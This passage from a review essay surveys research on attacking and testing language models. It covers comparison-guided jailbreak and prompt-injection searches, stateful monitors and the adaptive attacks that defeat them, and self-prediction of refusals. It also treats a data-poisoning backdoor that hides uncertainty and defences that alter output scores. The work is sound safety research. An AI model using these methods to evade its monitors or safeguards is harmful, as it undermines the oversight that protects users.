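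The second test used 56 prompt injections, and an attack counted as successful only if the model took the unwanted action, such as sending an email. Across five models, the success rate was 23 to 42 per cent before the search and 55 to 88 per cent after it. Comparisons and log-probabilities did about equally well on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. On Llama-3.1-70B, comparisons reached 75.0 per cent and log-probabilities reached 61.4 per cent.

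For the third test, Zhang and colleagues took 50 harmful requests and allowed 200 queries for each. They started from the prompt templates that Andriushchenko and colleagues had written for particular models.

| Target model | Before the search | Log-probabilities | Comparisons | Average queries with comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8% | 100% | 100% | 32.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0% | 100% | 100% | 15.2 |
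| GPT-4 Turbo | 54% | 100% | 100% | 6.1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 28% | 56% | 98% | 4.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0% | Unavailable | 100% | 12.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | Unavailable | 40% | 79.3 |

The result for GPT-4.1 mini is surprising because a stated preference should give a searcher less information than an exact probability. Zhang and colleagues suggest that pushing directly for a compliant opening triggers the model's defences, while a request to compare two prompts looks harmless.

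Retries may also explain part of the result. The search used an average of 4.9 queries, which leaves little room for gradual improvement. If every new suffix had a 28 per cent chance of working, regardless of the model's verdict, five tries would succeed 81 per cent of the time. Zhang and colleagues compared their search with the unsearched prompt and with log-probabilities, but neither baseline shows what the same search would achieve with random verdicts. When Labunets and colleagues ran that kind of control in their attack on Gemini, it accounted for a little under half of the improvement.

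The starting template also matters. When the search on Claude Sonnet 3.5 began with a random suffix instead, success fell from 100 to 78 per cent and the average number of queries more than doubled. On Llama-3.1-70B, the random start made almost no difference.

### Whether more capable models are more exposed

Zhang and colleagues conclude that more capable models are easier to attack this way because they make better comparisons. The Qwen results fit the claim well, as the attack's success rate on images rises from 5.3 to 21.0 to 47.4 per cent as the models get larger.

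However, the smaller Qwen models were not sturdier, since the search fooled the 3B and 7B models on more than nine pictures in ten when it used their log-probabilities. The 3B model's comparisons gave the search no useful information, because the model always chose the first picture, even after the researchers swapped the order. A low success rate with comparisons can therefore come from a fragile model that compares badly. Comparing badly gives the Qwen models little protection, because anyone can download them and read their log-probabilities.

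Outside the Qwen family, the pattern mostly disappears. The two Llama models differ by one picture. GPT-5 mini was harder to fool than the older GPT-4o mini, but the gap is only nine pictures and could be partly chance. Claude Haiku 3.5 was the easiest of the three Claude models to fool, ahead of the larger Opus 4. On harmful requests, all 50 attacks succeeded on Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 20 succeeded on Claude Sonnet 4, a difference too large to be chance.

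The prompt injection results are inconclusive because Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 3.5 extra defensive instructions and used different injected text for different models.

The search's success depends on how well a model compares two inputs and how hard the model is to push into failure. More capable models probably compare inputs better, but newer models have also had different safety training. The 40 per cent success rate for Claude Sonnet 4 could come from poor comparisons, unwillingness to compare or real resistance to failure, and we can't separate these causes using the rate alone. A cleaner test would be to train only a model's skill at comparing inputs and then repeat the search.

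### Changing a model's safety judgement by training

*Safety Paradox* (Hoang, Le and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment of that kind on a related ability, telling harmful text from harmless text. The attack uses this ability against the model in a single query, without search or comparisons. It therefore bears on the broader claim that better self-assessment leaves a model more exposed, but not directly on Zhang and colleagues' method.

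Across 30 open models, the accuracy of a model's safety judgements correlated at 0.80 with the attack's success rate. Models with better judgement also tend to be newer, larger and better at following complicated instructions, any of which could make the attack work. Hoang and colleagues therefore trained two versions of each of four models. They rewarded one version for correct safety judgements and the other at random, which was meant to make its judgement worse. The table gives the attack success rate on 520 harmful requests, with the percentage-point change in judgement accuracy in brackets.

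| Target model | Original | Trained for better judgement | Trained with random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 52.3% | 57.1% (+0.5) | 48.9% (−1.2) |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 82.8% | 84.6% (+0.5) | 81.5% (−3.2) |
| Falcon3-7B | 19.6% | 31.2% (+7.2) | 18.1% (−3.7) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81.1% | 90.3% (+2.5) | 24.4% (−8.4) |

All eight changes went in the predicted direction, and scores on mathematics and general knowledge hardly moved. This is better evidence of causation than the correlation is. But only Llama became much safer when its judgement got worse. The other three drops, of 1.3 to 3.4 points, are small enough to be due to chance, and Llama's drop of 56.7 points is out of proportion to the change in its judgement. The random rewards may have disrupted something else that the attack relies on.

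Good judgement doesn't always make a model vulnerable, either. The attack succeeded on 99.0 per cent of requests with GPT-5 Chat, but on 33.7 per cent with GPT-5, which reasons before it answers. With gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, the rate fell from 98.7 per cent without reasoning to 0.2 per cent with a lot of reasoning. Hoang and colleagues credit training that teaches these models to recall safety rules and apply them as they reason. Reasoning alone is not enough, since it raised the rate on Qwen 3.6 35B from 43.5 to 95.2 per cent.

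### Refusing to compare

If a model refuses to compare two inputs, the search has no signal to follow. GPT-4o mini consistently refused in the test with harmful requests. Zhang and colleagues suggest training other models to do the same whenever their answer could guide an attack.

It is hard to know when a model should refuse to compare two inputs. People who moderate content, test models or write safety training data have good reasons to ask which of two prompts is riskier, so a model that refused every such question would be less useful. Many comparisons also look innocent. If a model is asked which of two nearly identical photographs is less likely to show a fish, it can recognize an attack only by noticing the pattern over many queries. Even if the model refuses, someone with log-probabilities, or with enough queries to learn from successes and failures, can search without its comparisons.

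### Detecting runs of similar queries

A provider can instead look for the search itself, which sends many slightly different versions of one input. *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (Sabolić, Basani and colleagues, 2026) tests such a monitor, using a design from *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026). The monitor converts every query into a vector and groups it with similar earlier queries, including those from other accounts. When a group reaches five queries, a language model checks whether a sample of them forms an attack. If it flags the sample, the monitor blocks every later query that falls into the group.

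Sabolić and colleagues tried two existing search attacks on 35 harmful behaviours. The attacks got a harmful request through for 77 and 80 per cent of the behaviours when a filter judged each query separately, and for 0 and 9 per cent with the monitor added. Once the monitor had blocked a group, every further attempt got the same answer, which gave the search no new information. However, attackers who adapted to the monitor reached success rates of up to 100 per cent.

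The monitor also blocked 3.5 per cent of harmless queries, compared with 0.35 per cent for the filter alone. At ChatGPT's volume, that would be about 88 million wrongly blocked messages a day. Real traffic may differ from the public chat logs used in the test. Sabolić and colleagues expect that better instructions for the reviewing model could lower the rate.

They did not test a search guided by comparisons, which may be harder to catch because it can take so few queries. Their two attacks had budgets of 9,600 and 250,000 queries per behaviour. Zhang and colleagues needed an average of only 4.9 queries per search on GPT-4.1 mini, so many of their searches would have ended before the monitor reviewed a group. Their searches on Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 79.3 queries, which would have given the monitor many more to review. An attacker with many requests would also send more queries in total.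 All 50 searches on GPT-4.1 mini used about 245 queries built on similar templates, and a monitor that groups queries across accounts might well group these.

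## Whether a model can say in advance where it will fail

A tester can ask the target model whether it would comply with a request, or how often it gives in when users argue with it, instead of asking which of two inputs is closer to failure. The answers are self-predictions, and a tester needs only text access to get them.

Asking a model to predict whether it will fail on one short prompt saves almost no money, because sending the prompt itself costs about the same. A prediction would be more useful if the reply were long or expensive to check, if the failure were too rare to show up in a few samples, or if one prediction covered a whole class of prompts.

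### What a self-prediction has to beat

A model that predicts it will refuse to help build a bomb will usually be right, but anyone who has used a chatbot could make the same prediction. The prediction reveals something particular to that model only if it is more accurate than what another model would predict about it, and than what the same model would predict about AI systems in general. Researchers call this extra information privileged access. Privileged access matters because developers test a new model largely to find out where it differs from others, and a generic prediction can't show that.

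The usual test comes from *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2025; first released in 2024). They fine-tuned a model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour. Each example paired a prompt with a question about the model's reply, such as what its second character would be or whether the model would favour the more profitable of two options. They then fine-tuned a second model on the same number and kind of examples, also about the first model's behaviour, and tested both models on unfamiliar tasks.

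Binder and colleagues found that Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5 per cent of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly only 31.8 per cent of the time. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour correctly 49.4 per cent of the time and Llama predicted GPT-4o's correctly 36.6 per cent of the time, so the advantage in self-prediction doesn't come from one model being more capable. The researchers also trained GPT-4o further on replies from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which changed its behaviour. Without new training in self-prediction, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4 per cent of the time and the old behaviour 21.7 per cent of the time.

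The researchers suspect that the model works out the start of its reply internally and then reads off the property it was asked to predict. This would explain why the models failed on properties of longer replies, such as the name of the main character in a story. Before the fine-tuning, the models also did only about as well as always guessing the most common answer. Both limits matter to testers, who mostly work with models without this fine-tuning and look for failures that depend on the whole reply.

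Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) argue in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* that a model could describe itself better than it describes a very different model without any privileged access, because similar models behave alike and every model is most similar to itself. A fairer comparison uses a nearly identical model, such as a copy trained from a different random starting point.

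Song and colleagues tested 21 open models without fine-tuning. They showed each model pairs of sentences, asked which was better English, and compared its answers with the log-probabilities it assigned to the sentences. The correlation never exceeded 0.25. Once they allowed for similarity between models, a model's answers predicted its own log-probabilities no better than another model's. The same was true when they asked which of two words better continued a text. For these tasks, at least, a tester without access to a model's log-probabilities can't recover them by asking the model.

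Later results are mixed. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B learned to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their answers, but neither predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did after the same training. By contrast, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's explanations of its own answers helped outsiders predict its behaviour more than other models' explanations did, even when the other models were stronger.

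Some researchers test directly whether models have access to their internal states. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, inserted the activation pattern for a concept into Claude models and asked whether they noticed anything. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, added a case in which the prompt was unusual but nothing was inserted, and four open models often reported an insertion anyway. They conclude that such reports may reflect a general sensitivity to anything odd. Neither experiment asked the models to predict a failure.

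### Predicting refusals

*Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (Gondil, 2026) tested whether models can predict their own refusals, a behaviour that matters for safety. It used 300 requests on ten sensitive topics, each in three wordings, and grouped them into five levels from clearly safe to clearly harmful. Each model saw a request, predicted whether it would refuse and rated its confidence from 1 to 5. It then received the same request in a new conversation, with no record of the prediction.

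Gondil measures how well the predictions separate the two outcomes with a quantity called d′. If $H$ is the share of actual refusals that the model predicted, and $F$ is the share of answered requests for which it wrongly predicted a refusal, then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

where $z$ converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. A model that predicted 95 per cent of its refusals, and wrongly expected to refuse 10 per cent of the requests it answered, would score 1.64 + 1.28, or about 2.9. Guessing scores zero.

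| Target model | d′ | Accuracy | Accuracy when wordings got different outcomes | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.51 | 93.0% | 75% | 0.048 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.25 | 95.7% | 78–79% | 0.017 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.40 | 88.9% | 66–69% | 0.095 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.29 | 80.0% | 56–67% | 0.216 |

Llama can have both a high d′ and low accuracy because a general lean towards one answer does not affect d′. It predicted too many refusals, and its predictions were right for only 68.7 per cent of the requests that it consistently answered. Its confidence was also misleading, since predictions with the highest confidence rating were right 76.3 per cent of the time, which is less than its overall accuracy.

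The overall accuracies are high partly because many of the requests were easy to predict. Gondil reports that models refused only 0.3 per cent of level 3 requests and 57 per cent of level 4 requests. Suppose they also answered nearly everything at levels 1 and 2 and refused nearly everything at level 5. A rule that predicted refusal at levels 4 and 5 and compliance elsewhere would be right about 93 per cent of the time without consulting the model. The study doesn't compare the models' predictions with another model's predictions or with answers to a question about AI systems in general, so it doesn't show that the models used any information specific to themselves.

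The models did much worse on a harder test, the requests whose three wordings did not all get the same outcome. Predicting the more common outcome for all three wordings would be right two times in three, about as often as GPT-5.2 was. With one reply to each wording, a request's refusal rate can only be 0, 33, 67 or 100 per cent. This would explain why hardly any requests had rates between 40 and 60 per cent, which Gondil takes as a sign that models are rarely undecided.

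The results also depend on what counts as a refusal. Claude and GPT-5.2 often decline part of a request and help with the rest, and the main analysis counts these replies as refusals. When Gondil counted only complete refusals, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell to 56.8 per cent.

About two-thirds of Claude Sonnet 4.5's wrong predictions were among the 15 per cent that it rated below the highest confidence, so a tester could look there first for unexpected behaviour. This would not work for GPT-5.2, which gave the highest confidence rating to 80 per cent of its wrong predictions. However, an unexpected reply is often harmless. Nearly all of Claude Sonnet 4's 63 errors were requests that it predicted it would refuse but then answered. More than a third of the 63 were at level 3, where answering was the normal response.

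### Predicting rates across situations

*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) includes the controls that the refusal study lacks. It uses nine evaluations of behaviours such as giving in to pressure, cheating for a higher score, lying and breaking company policy. Each evaluation measures a rate under each of several conditions. For giving in to pressure, for example, each condition is an academic subject, and the rate is how often the model abandons a correct answer after the user disagrees.

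They asked models to predict these rates and calculated the correlation between predicted and measured rates across conditions. A correlation of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly in line with the measured rates. A correlation of 0 means that they are no help in ranking the conditions, and a model that predicted the same rate everywhere also scored 0. The averages over nine models, three of them tested both with and without reasoning, were:

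| Basis of the prediction | Correlation with the target's behaviour |
|---|---|
| Description of the situation, asked about itself | 0.04 |
| Description of the situation, asked about AI assistants in general | 0.16 |
| Its own measured rates in other conditions | 0.19 |
| The same record, read by a different model | 0.28 |
| The exact test questions, asked about itself | 0.24 |
| The exact test questions, asked about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
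| Other models' predictions about themselves from the exact questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured rates | 0.53 |

Models predicted their behaviour better when they saw the exact questions, but not when they were asked about "you". The difference between 0.24 and 0.28 is small enough to be due to chance. Other models' predictions about themselves matched the target model's behaviour better than the target's own predictions did. Blandfort and Pawar also compared each model's predictions with every model's behaviour. The predictions correlated at 0.27 with the model's own behaviour and at 0.25 with the other models' behaviour.

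A model can't show self-knowledge where all models behave alike, so the researchers also estimated how much of the variation was specific to each model. The share was about 4 per cent for knowledge of academic subjects, since most models find the same subjects hard. It was about 97 per cent for breaking company policy, which left plenty of room for self-knowledge. Yet the correlation between the models' predictions and their behaviour on company policy was only 0.11, even when they were shown the test questions.

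The wording did affect the predicted rates. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI assistants in general, and 9 points lower when they saw the exact questions. On academic knowledge, where a high rate is good, they predicted higher rates for themselves. Blandfort and Pawar added this analysis after seeing the test results, so it is weaker evidence than the comparisons they had planned.

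Over all nine evaluations, models' self-reports from a description were on average 19 points too low, compared with 7 points for the question about AI assistants in general. Much of the difference comes from models predicting a rate of exactly zero for themselves. In a separate test of wordings, 72 per cent of models' predictions about themselves were exactly zero, compared with 49 per cent of those about AI assistants in general. The general question was less accurate for cheating to get a higher score, where it overstated the rate by 31 points, while the question about "you" understated it by 2.

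One test looked for hidden knowledge by asking models how many actions on a list they would take, but not which ones, so that they had no need to deny any particular action. The rates inferred from their answers had no correlation with their behaviour. Forcing models to choose between two situations worked better, with a correlation of 0.22, which fits the evidence that models are better at comparing than at rating.

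Larger models were not clearly better at this. On four evaluations, the correlation between self-reports and behaviour was only 0.02 higher for Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro than for smaller models, although given the uncertainty the gain could be as large as 0.17. Training models on records of their own behaviour improved their predictions of that behaviour. But the training also changed the behaviour, so a model's predictions could partly describe how it behaved before training. The improvement also did not extend broadly to other evaluations.

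### Why refusals are easier to predict

The two studies tested different kinds of prediction, so their results are compatible. Gondil's models were given the request, and most requests were plainly acceptable or plainly not. A model could predict its response from how harmful the request looked, which also strongly affects whether it refuses. To predict how often it gives in on law questions compared with chemistry questions, a model would need the combined results of many conversations it has never been shown.

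Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a model has difficulty predicting how often it will do something across many prompts because that rate follows from its weights as a whole, and no single pass through the network computes it. When the model reads a single prompt, however, its activations already contain the information that will determine its reply, so training can teach the model to report it.

The gap also looks wider because the studies used different measures. Any sensible guess scores well on a set of requests that runs from clearly safe to clearly harmful, whereas a high correlation within one evaluation requires finer distinctions. When Gondil looked at requests with mixed outcomes, much of the models' advantage disappeared. The study didn't include a generic question, which might have done just as well on the easy requests.

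A model's predictions about its own behavior work best when the request already makes the outcome fairly obvious. This limits their value for finding failures, because a tester gains most from help when the outcome is harder to guess.

### Reading activations instead of asking

With white-box access, a tester can read the model's activations instead of asking it whether it will fail. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict something from those activations. Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, trained probes on the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model began its reply.

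*Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* describes a program that uses a probe to predict how a model will behave before it replies. The program makes a prediction only when the probe's confidence is above a threshold, which is set on separate examples so that at least 90 per cent of the predictions above it are right. Otherwise, the model replies as usual. On a mixture of harmful and harmless requests, with a model instructed to refuse the harmful ones, the probe made a prediction for 83 per cent of requests and was right on over 90 per cent of them. Fewer than 1,000 examples were often enough to train a probe. The paper's conference version reports that a warning system built on such probes reduced successful jailbreaks by 91 per cent. A tester could use the same kind of probe to decide which prompts to send first.

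The probes did worse on longer replies, much like the models Binder and colleagues trained. They also couldn't predict whether the answer to a multiple-choice question would be wrong. Ashok and May's explanation is that activations can show what the model is about to do, but not whether something it has learned is false.

What the probe has learned to predict also matters. Many safety filters use the model's activations to score how harmful a prompt looks, on the assumption that a high score means a dangerous prompt. In *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested whether such a score also predicts which attacks will work. They put 100 harmful requests into jailbreak templates and sent both the original and the templated versions to Llama-3.1-8B.

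The templates raised the number of harmful replies from 5 to 27. The score still separated harmful from harmless requests reasonably well, though its AUC fell from 0.936 to 0.803. Among the 100 harmful requests in templates, its AUC for predicting which attacks would succeed was 0.220, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Successful attacks therefore mostly had lower scores than failed ones.

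A filter set to block about 5 per cent of harmless prompts stopped 42.5 per cent of the attacks that would have failed anyway, but only 14.8 per cent of those that would have succeeded. A likely reason is that the model refuses requests it recognises as harmful, so the harmful requests that get through are the ones it is least likely to recognise. Luo and colleagues treat a similar explanation as a hypothesis.

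A tester who already knows that a set of requests is harmful could instead start with the lowest scores. This would work fairly well on this Llama model, where reversing the order gives an AUC of 0.78. On Mistral, the AUC was 0.491, so the score was close to useless in either direction. The Llama result is based on only 27 successes labelled by an automatic judge, and a second judge accepted just 14 of them.

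A better approach is to train the probe on outcomes. Luo and colleagues trained one on the same activations, labeled by whether each attack had succeeded, and reached an AUC of 0.930. The AUC was 0.875 on a type of template the probe had not seen, and 0.725 on a separate collection of jailbreak prompts, where a classifier based on the words alone reached 0.651. The activations therefore contain information about coming failures, but extracting it requires examples of known failures. Luo and colleagues also cite earlier work in which similar probes did worse than chance on unfamiliar kinds of attack.

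### Choosing tests by self-prediction

Gondil scored models' predictions on fixed sets of tests, as did Blandfort and Pawar. Neither study used the predictions to decide what to test next. Zhang and colleagues came closest to a search guided by self-assessment. Their search followed the target model's comparisons between inputs, but they did not run a control that replaced those comparisons with random verdicts.

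The correlations allow a rough estimate of how much the predictions could help a tester. Suppose that failure rates across many kinds of situation average 10 per cent, with a standard deviation of 5 points, and that the tester examines only the tenth of situations with the highest predicted failure rates. If predicted and actual rates both follow a bell curve, the average failure rate in that tenth would be 10.4 per cent with a correlation of 0.04, 12.1 per cent with 0.24, 14.7 per cent with 0.53, and 18.8 per cent with perfect predictions.

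If a model underestimated its chance of failure by the same amount in every situation, the ranking of situations would stay the same, and a tester could still use it to decide what to test first. A model that answers zero for every situation is worse, because its answers give the tester no ranking to use.

It seems better to start where other models have failed, since their measured rates gave the correlation of 0.53. Testing the target on similar cases was a weaker guide. Blandfort and Pawar had another model write new scenarios of the same kind, and the target's behaviour on these had a correlation of only 0.14 with its behaviour on the real tests. The exception was a set of scenarios in which an AI agent could blackmail someone, leak secrets or let a person die. For that set, the new scenarios gave a correlation of 0.56, compared with 0.18 for the target's own predictions from the exact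 questions.

*Position* (2026) proposes making self-prediction part of the search. A model would receive a rule and write a prompt it expects will make it break the rule. The program would then run each prompt on the same model, keep those that succeed and train on them. Because the program would test every prompt, a wrong self-prediction would waste a query but wouldn't mislead anyone about the model's safety.

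As in the other studies, a test of this proposal would need to check whether the model writes better attacks on itself than a different model writes against it after the same training. The training might also change how the model responds to its own prompts, as it did in Blandfort and Pawar's experiments, so a tester would have to retry each successful prompt on the original model.

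## When the reported probabilities are wrong, altered or withheld

A wrong probability estimate can hide failures when a tester uses it to decide which prompts to skip, because nobody sees how the model responds to those prompts. It does little harm if the tester runs every prompt anyway. Post-training can unintentionally make a model overconfident. An outsider can change the estimates through the prompt or the training data, and a provider can alter or withhold them. A model can also underreport its failures.

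### Overconfidence after post-training

Nakkiran and colleagues offer a theory of why base models are well calibrated on short answers. Suppose a base model gives its most likely answer a probability of 0.7 on questions where that answer is right only 60 per cent of the time. It would predict its training text better if it moved some probability to other answers, and ordinary training tends to find such simple improvements. The theory applies only when the model can predict from the question alone how it will probably answer, which is often impossible when it has to reason first. Base models that reasoned through school mathematics were underconfident. Their most common answer was nearly always right but made up only a modest share of their sampled answers.

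Reinforcement learning rewards good replies but has no term that corrects a gap between confidence and accuracy. In a comparison of three versions of Mistral 7B, the base model and a version trained on example replies were fairly well calibrated. Further training on preferences between replies made calibration much worse.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) measures the change on six models, using the probabilities of the four options in multiple-choice questions. It tests the instruction-tuned versions with and without the chat format, which marks who wrote each message. The table gives the expected calibration error.

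| Model | Base | Tuned, no chat format | Tuned, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

Average accuracy rose by about five percentage points from the first column to the last, even as the models' probabilities became a worse guide to which answers were wrong. Asking the models to state their confidence as a percentage didn't help. The tuned models' stated confidence had an error of 0.41 to 0.71, but this mostly reflects high confidence in wrong options, because the test asked about all four options in turn.

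Confidence also depended on who seemed to have given the answer. When the same answer appeared as the model's own reply instead of the user's suggestion, average confidence was 16 to 27 points higher, depending on how the researchers asked. A tester who asks a model to judge one of its own replies should therefore present the reply as someone else's.

Developers train reasoning models partly by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen3-8B's average confidence on competition mathematics rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98 during such training. Its overconfidence error, which counts only the confidence levels at which confidence exceeds accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

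They argue that the objective itself causes this. For a problem $x$, it rewards only the total probability of correct replies,

$$\sum_{y \text{ correct}} p(y \mid x)$$

and they say that every best solution puts all the probability on a single correct reply. Strictly, any division among correct replies scores equally well, so the argument shows that nothing in the objective prevents the collapse, not that it must happen.

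They have the model state its confidence after reasoning, and reward that statement separately from the answer. On five sets of mathematics problems, this cut calibration error from 0.435 to 0.128, while accuracy stayed about the same as with ordinary reinforcement learning. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning, which trains on example answers, restored good calibration in a Qwen3 4B model that had already been through reinforcement learning. More reinforcement learning narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy only because accuracy rose. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), the problem persists because developers rarely measure calibration and most benchmarks score "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer, which rewards guessing.

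This kind of miscalibration makes both token probabilities and confidence stated in words unreliable as estimates of the chance that an answer is right. A uniform shift would leave the ranking of answers intact, but in Ma and colleagues' experiment the variance of the model's confidence also fell, from 0.006 to about 0.001. Scores that close together are harder to rank, as clustered self-ratings are, and more of the model's errors will come with high confidence.

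The probability of producing a reply is still accurate under plain sampling, so prompt searches and importance sampling can go on relying on it.

### Uncertainty changed by an outsider

Small changes to a question can change the confidence a model states. Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, tested Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5 on three sets of questions, with four ways of asking for confidence. One of their programs repeatedly replaced words with synonyms, swapped neighbouring words or deleted words to try to lower the stated confidence. It succeeded on 42.5 per cent of questions, lowering confidence on those questions by an average of 17.6 points. Each success took about nine tries, so retries may explain part of the effect, as they did in the attack on Gemini.

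The program also changed 42 per cent of the answers that had been right and 74 per cent of those that had been wrong. If the difference holds for ordinary rewording, a tester could use it to look for errors, since answers that change under a harmless edit would be more likely to have been wrong than answers that stay the same.

Obadinma and Zhu also evolved strings of words that lower confidence on many questions when added to the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. Such a string could fill a review queue with answers that would not otherwise have had low confidence. They tested only attacks that lower confidence, whereas someone who wanted to hide errors would try to raise it.

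Poisoned training data can change the token probabilities themselves. Zeng, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty is Fragile*, fine-tuned four models on 2,000 multiple-choice questions, half of which contained a trigger such as a short piece of text. They minimised

$$\lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(U \,\|\, P_{\text{trigger}}\bigr) + \text{loss on the original answers}$$

The first term measures how far the model's probabilities on triggered questions are from $U$, which gives every option an equal share. The second term keeps the top answer the same. In a made-up case with six options, the model normally gives B a probability of 0.90 and each of the others 0.02, for an entropy of 0.49. With the trigger, B might get 0.18 and each of the others 0.164. The entropy rises to 1.79, almost the maximum, but greedy decoding still selects B.

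Zeng and colleagues counted the attack as a success if it raised the model's uncertainty at all. With the text trigger, it succeeded on 100 per cent of test questions for three models and 97.2 per cent for Yi-34B. The models behaved normally when the trigger was absent. On medical questions, which were not in the poisoned data, the success rate for Mistral 7B fell to 57.2 per cent.

The attack could stay hidden because greedy decoding always picks the top option. Under plain sampling, the model in the example would answer B 18 per cent of the time instead of 90, and anyone who drew 20 replies would notice. An attacker can therefore change token probabilities without changing the output only where the decoding method ignores the change. A model's stated confidence can be changed without changing its answer, regardless of the decoding method.

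### Altered scores for image classifiers

People who defend image classifiers have long tried to deny attackers a useful signal. Some defences made the gradients too flat or noisy to follow, which is called gradient masking. The images that fooled the classifier still existed, and attackers found them in other ways. Fu, Guo and Luo recall in *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) that attacks designed specifically for these defences soon broke many of them. Similarly, the language model R2D2 resisted random search but not a different template.

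Other defences leave the classifier alone and change the scores it returns. An attacker without the weights usually tracks the margin $m$, the score of the current class minus that of its nearest rival, and keeps any change to the image that lowers it. In *Adversarial Attack on Attackers* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2022), a program divides the possible margins into intervals of length $\tau$ and reverses the direction within each one:

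$$m_{\text{reported}} = 2\left\lfloor \frac{m}{\tau} \right\rfloor \tau + \tau - m$$

Suppose $\tau = 6$ and a change to the image lowers the true margin from 5 to 1. The reported margin rises from 1 to 5, so the attacker discards a change that had nearly succeeded. The predicted class stays the same, so ordinary users still get the right label.

With Chen and colleagues' defence, one classifier of small colour photographs kept 80.59 per cent accuracy under an attack with 2,500 queries per image, compared with 67.44 per cent for the best earlier defence, which trains on attacked images. Their defence also adjusted the scores so that they were better calibrated than the originals. Scores can therefore match observed accuracy on average and still lead a search in the wrong direction.

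An attacker who suspects this defence can search for higher margins instead. Chen and colleagues therefore designed a second version, with a wavy curve meant to mislead searches in both directions. Fu and colleagues countered it with a search that lowers the margin until progress stops, then raises it, and keeps alternating. On a large set of photographs, accuracy under attack fell from 61.7 to 41.5 per cent.

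Their replacement breaks the curve into many short pieces, so that the reported margin doesn't reliably show which of two images is closer to failure. The defence in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) instead chooses the reported probabilities so that the gradient an attacker would estimate from them points away from the true one. Both papers report good results against attacks that adapt to their defence. Chen and colleagues also reported good results against such attacks, but an attack by other researchers showed the weakness in their defence.

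These changes to the scores don't remove the model's failures. An attacker can still find them by watching only the predicted class, though Chen and colleagues estimate that this takes thousands of queries instead of dozens. If a tester searches using altered scores and finds no failures, that is poor evidence that the model is safe.

### Log-probabilities that providers round or withhold

Rounding does less harm than deliberate reversal, and its effect depends on whether the provider rounds probabilities or log-probabilities. If probabilities were rounded to two decimal places, a rise from one in a million to one in 1,000 would not show. A search could still detect each tripling of a probability if log-probabilities were rounded to the nearest 0.1, because tripling adds about 1.1 to the log-probability.

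Access to OpenAI's log-probabilities depends on the model and its settings, according to users on the company's developer forum. In *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*, one user confirms that GPT-4.1 nano, which doesn't reason before answering, accepts a request for the log-probabilities of the top 20 tokens. In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, another user gets log-probabilities from GPT-5.1 with reasoning switched off, but an empty list when the reply also has to follow a fixed format. The error message about reasoning models that users of the GPT-5 series have met therefore doesn't fully explain when log-probabilities are available, and later models may differ.

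Switching reasoning off to get log-probabilities changes what the tester is measuring. In Hoang and colleagues' experiments, an attack that nearly always worked on gpt-oss-20b without reasoning almost never worked when the model reasoned at length. An accurate log-probability from one setting can therefore be almost useless for predicting what the model will do in the other.

There is less evidence that providers alter the values they return. A user in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* guesses that OpenAI computed a separate set of probabilities for its interface to hide special tokens. Hidden sampling rules can also cause a mismatch. According to *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, some GPT-5 models used to reject any top-p setting other than 0.98, which cuts off the least likely tokens.

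Withholding log-probabilities prevents both attackers and outside testers from using methods that need them. Both groups can still work from the model's text output, by asking for comparisons or by learning from which attempts succeed and which fail. The developer has the weights, so it can still measure all the probabilities.

### Self-reports about forced replies

A model's account of its own replies is a different kind of evidence from its probabilities, and it can be wrong even about a reply that is still in the conversation. In *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026) gave ten open models 1,085 harmful requests, forced each reply to start with a compliant opening, and let the model write the rest. They then asked the model whether it had meant to give that reply or had given it by accident.

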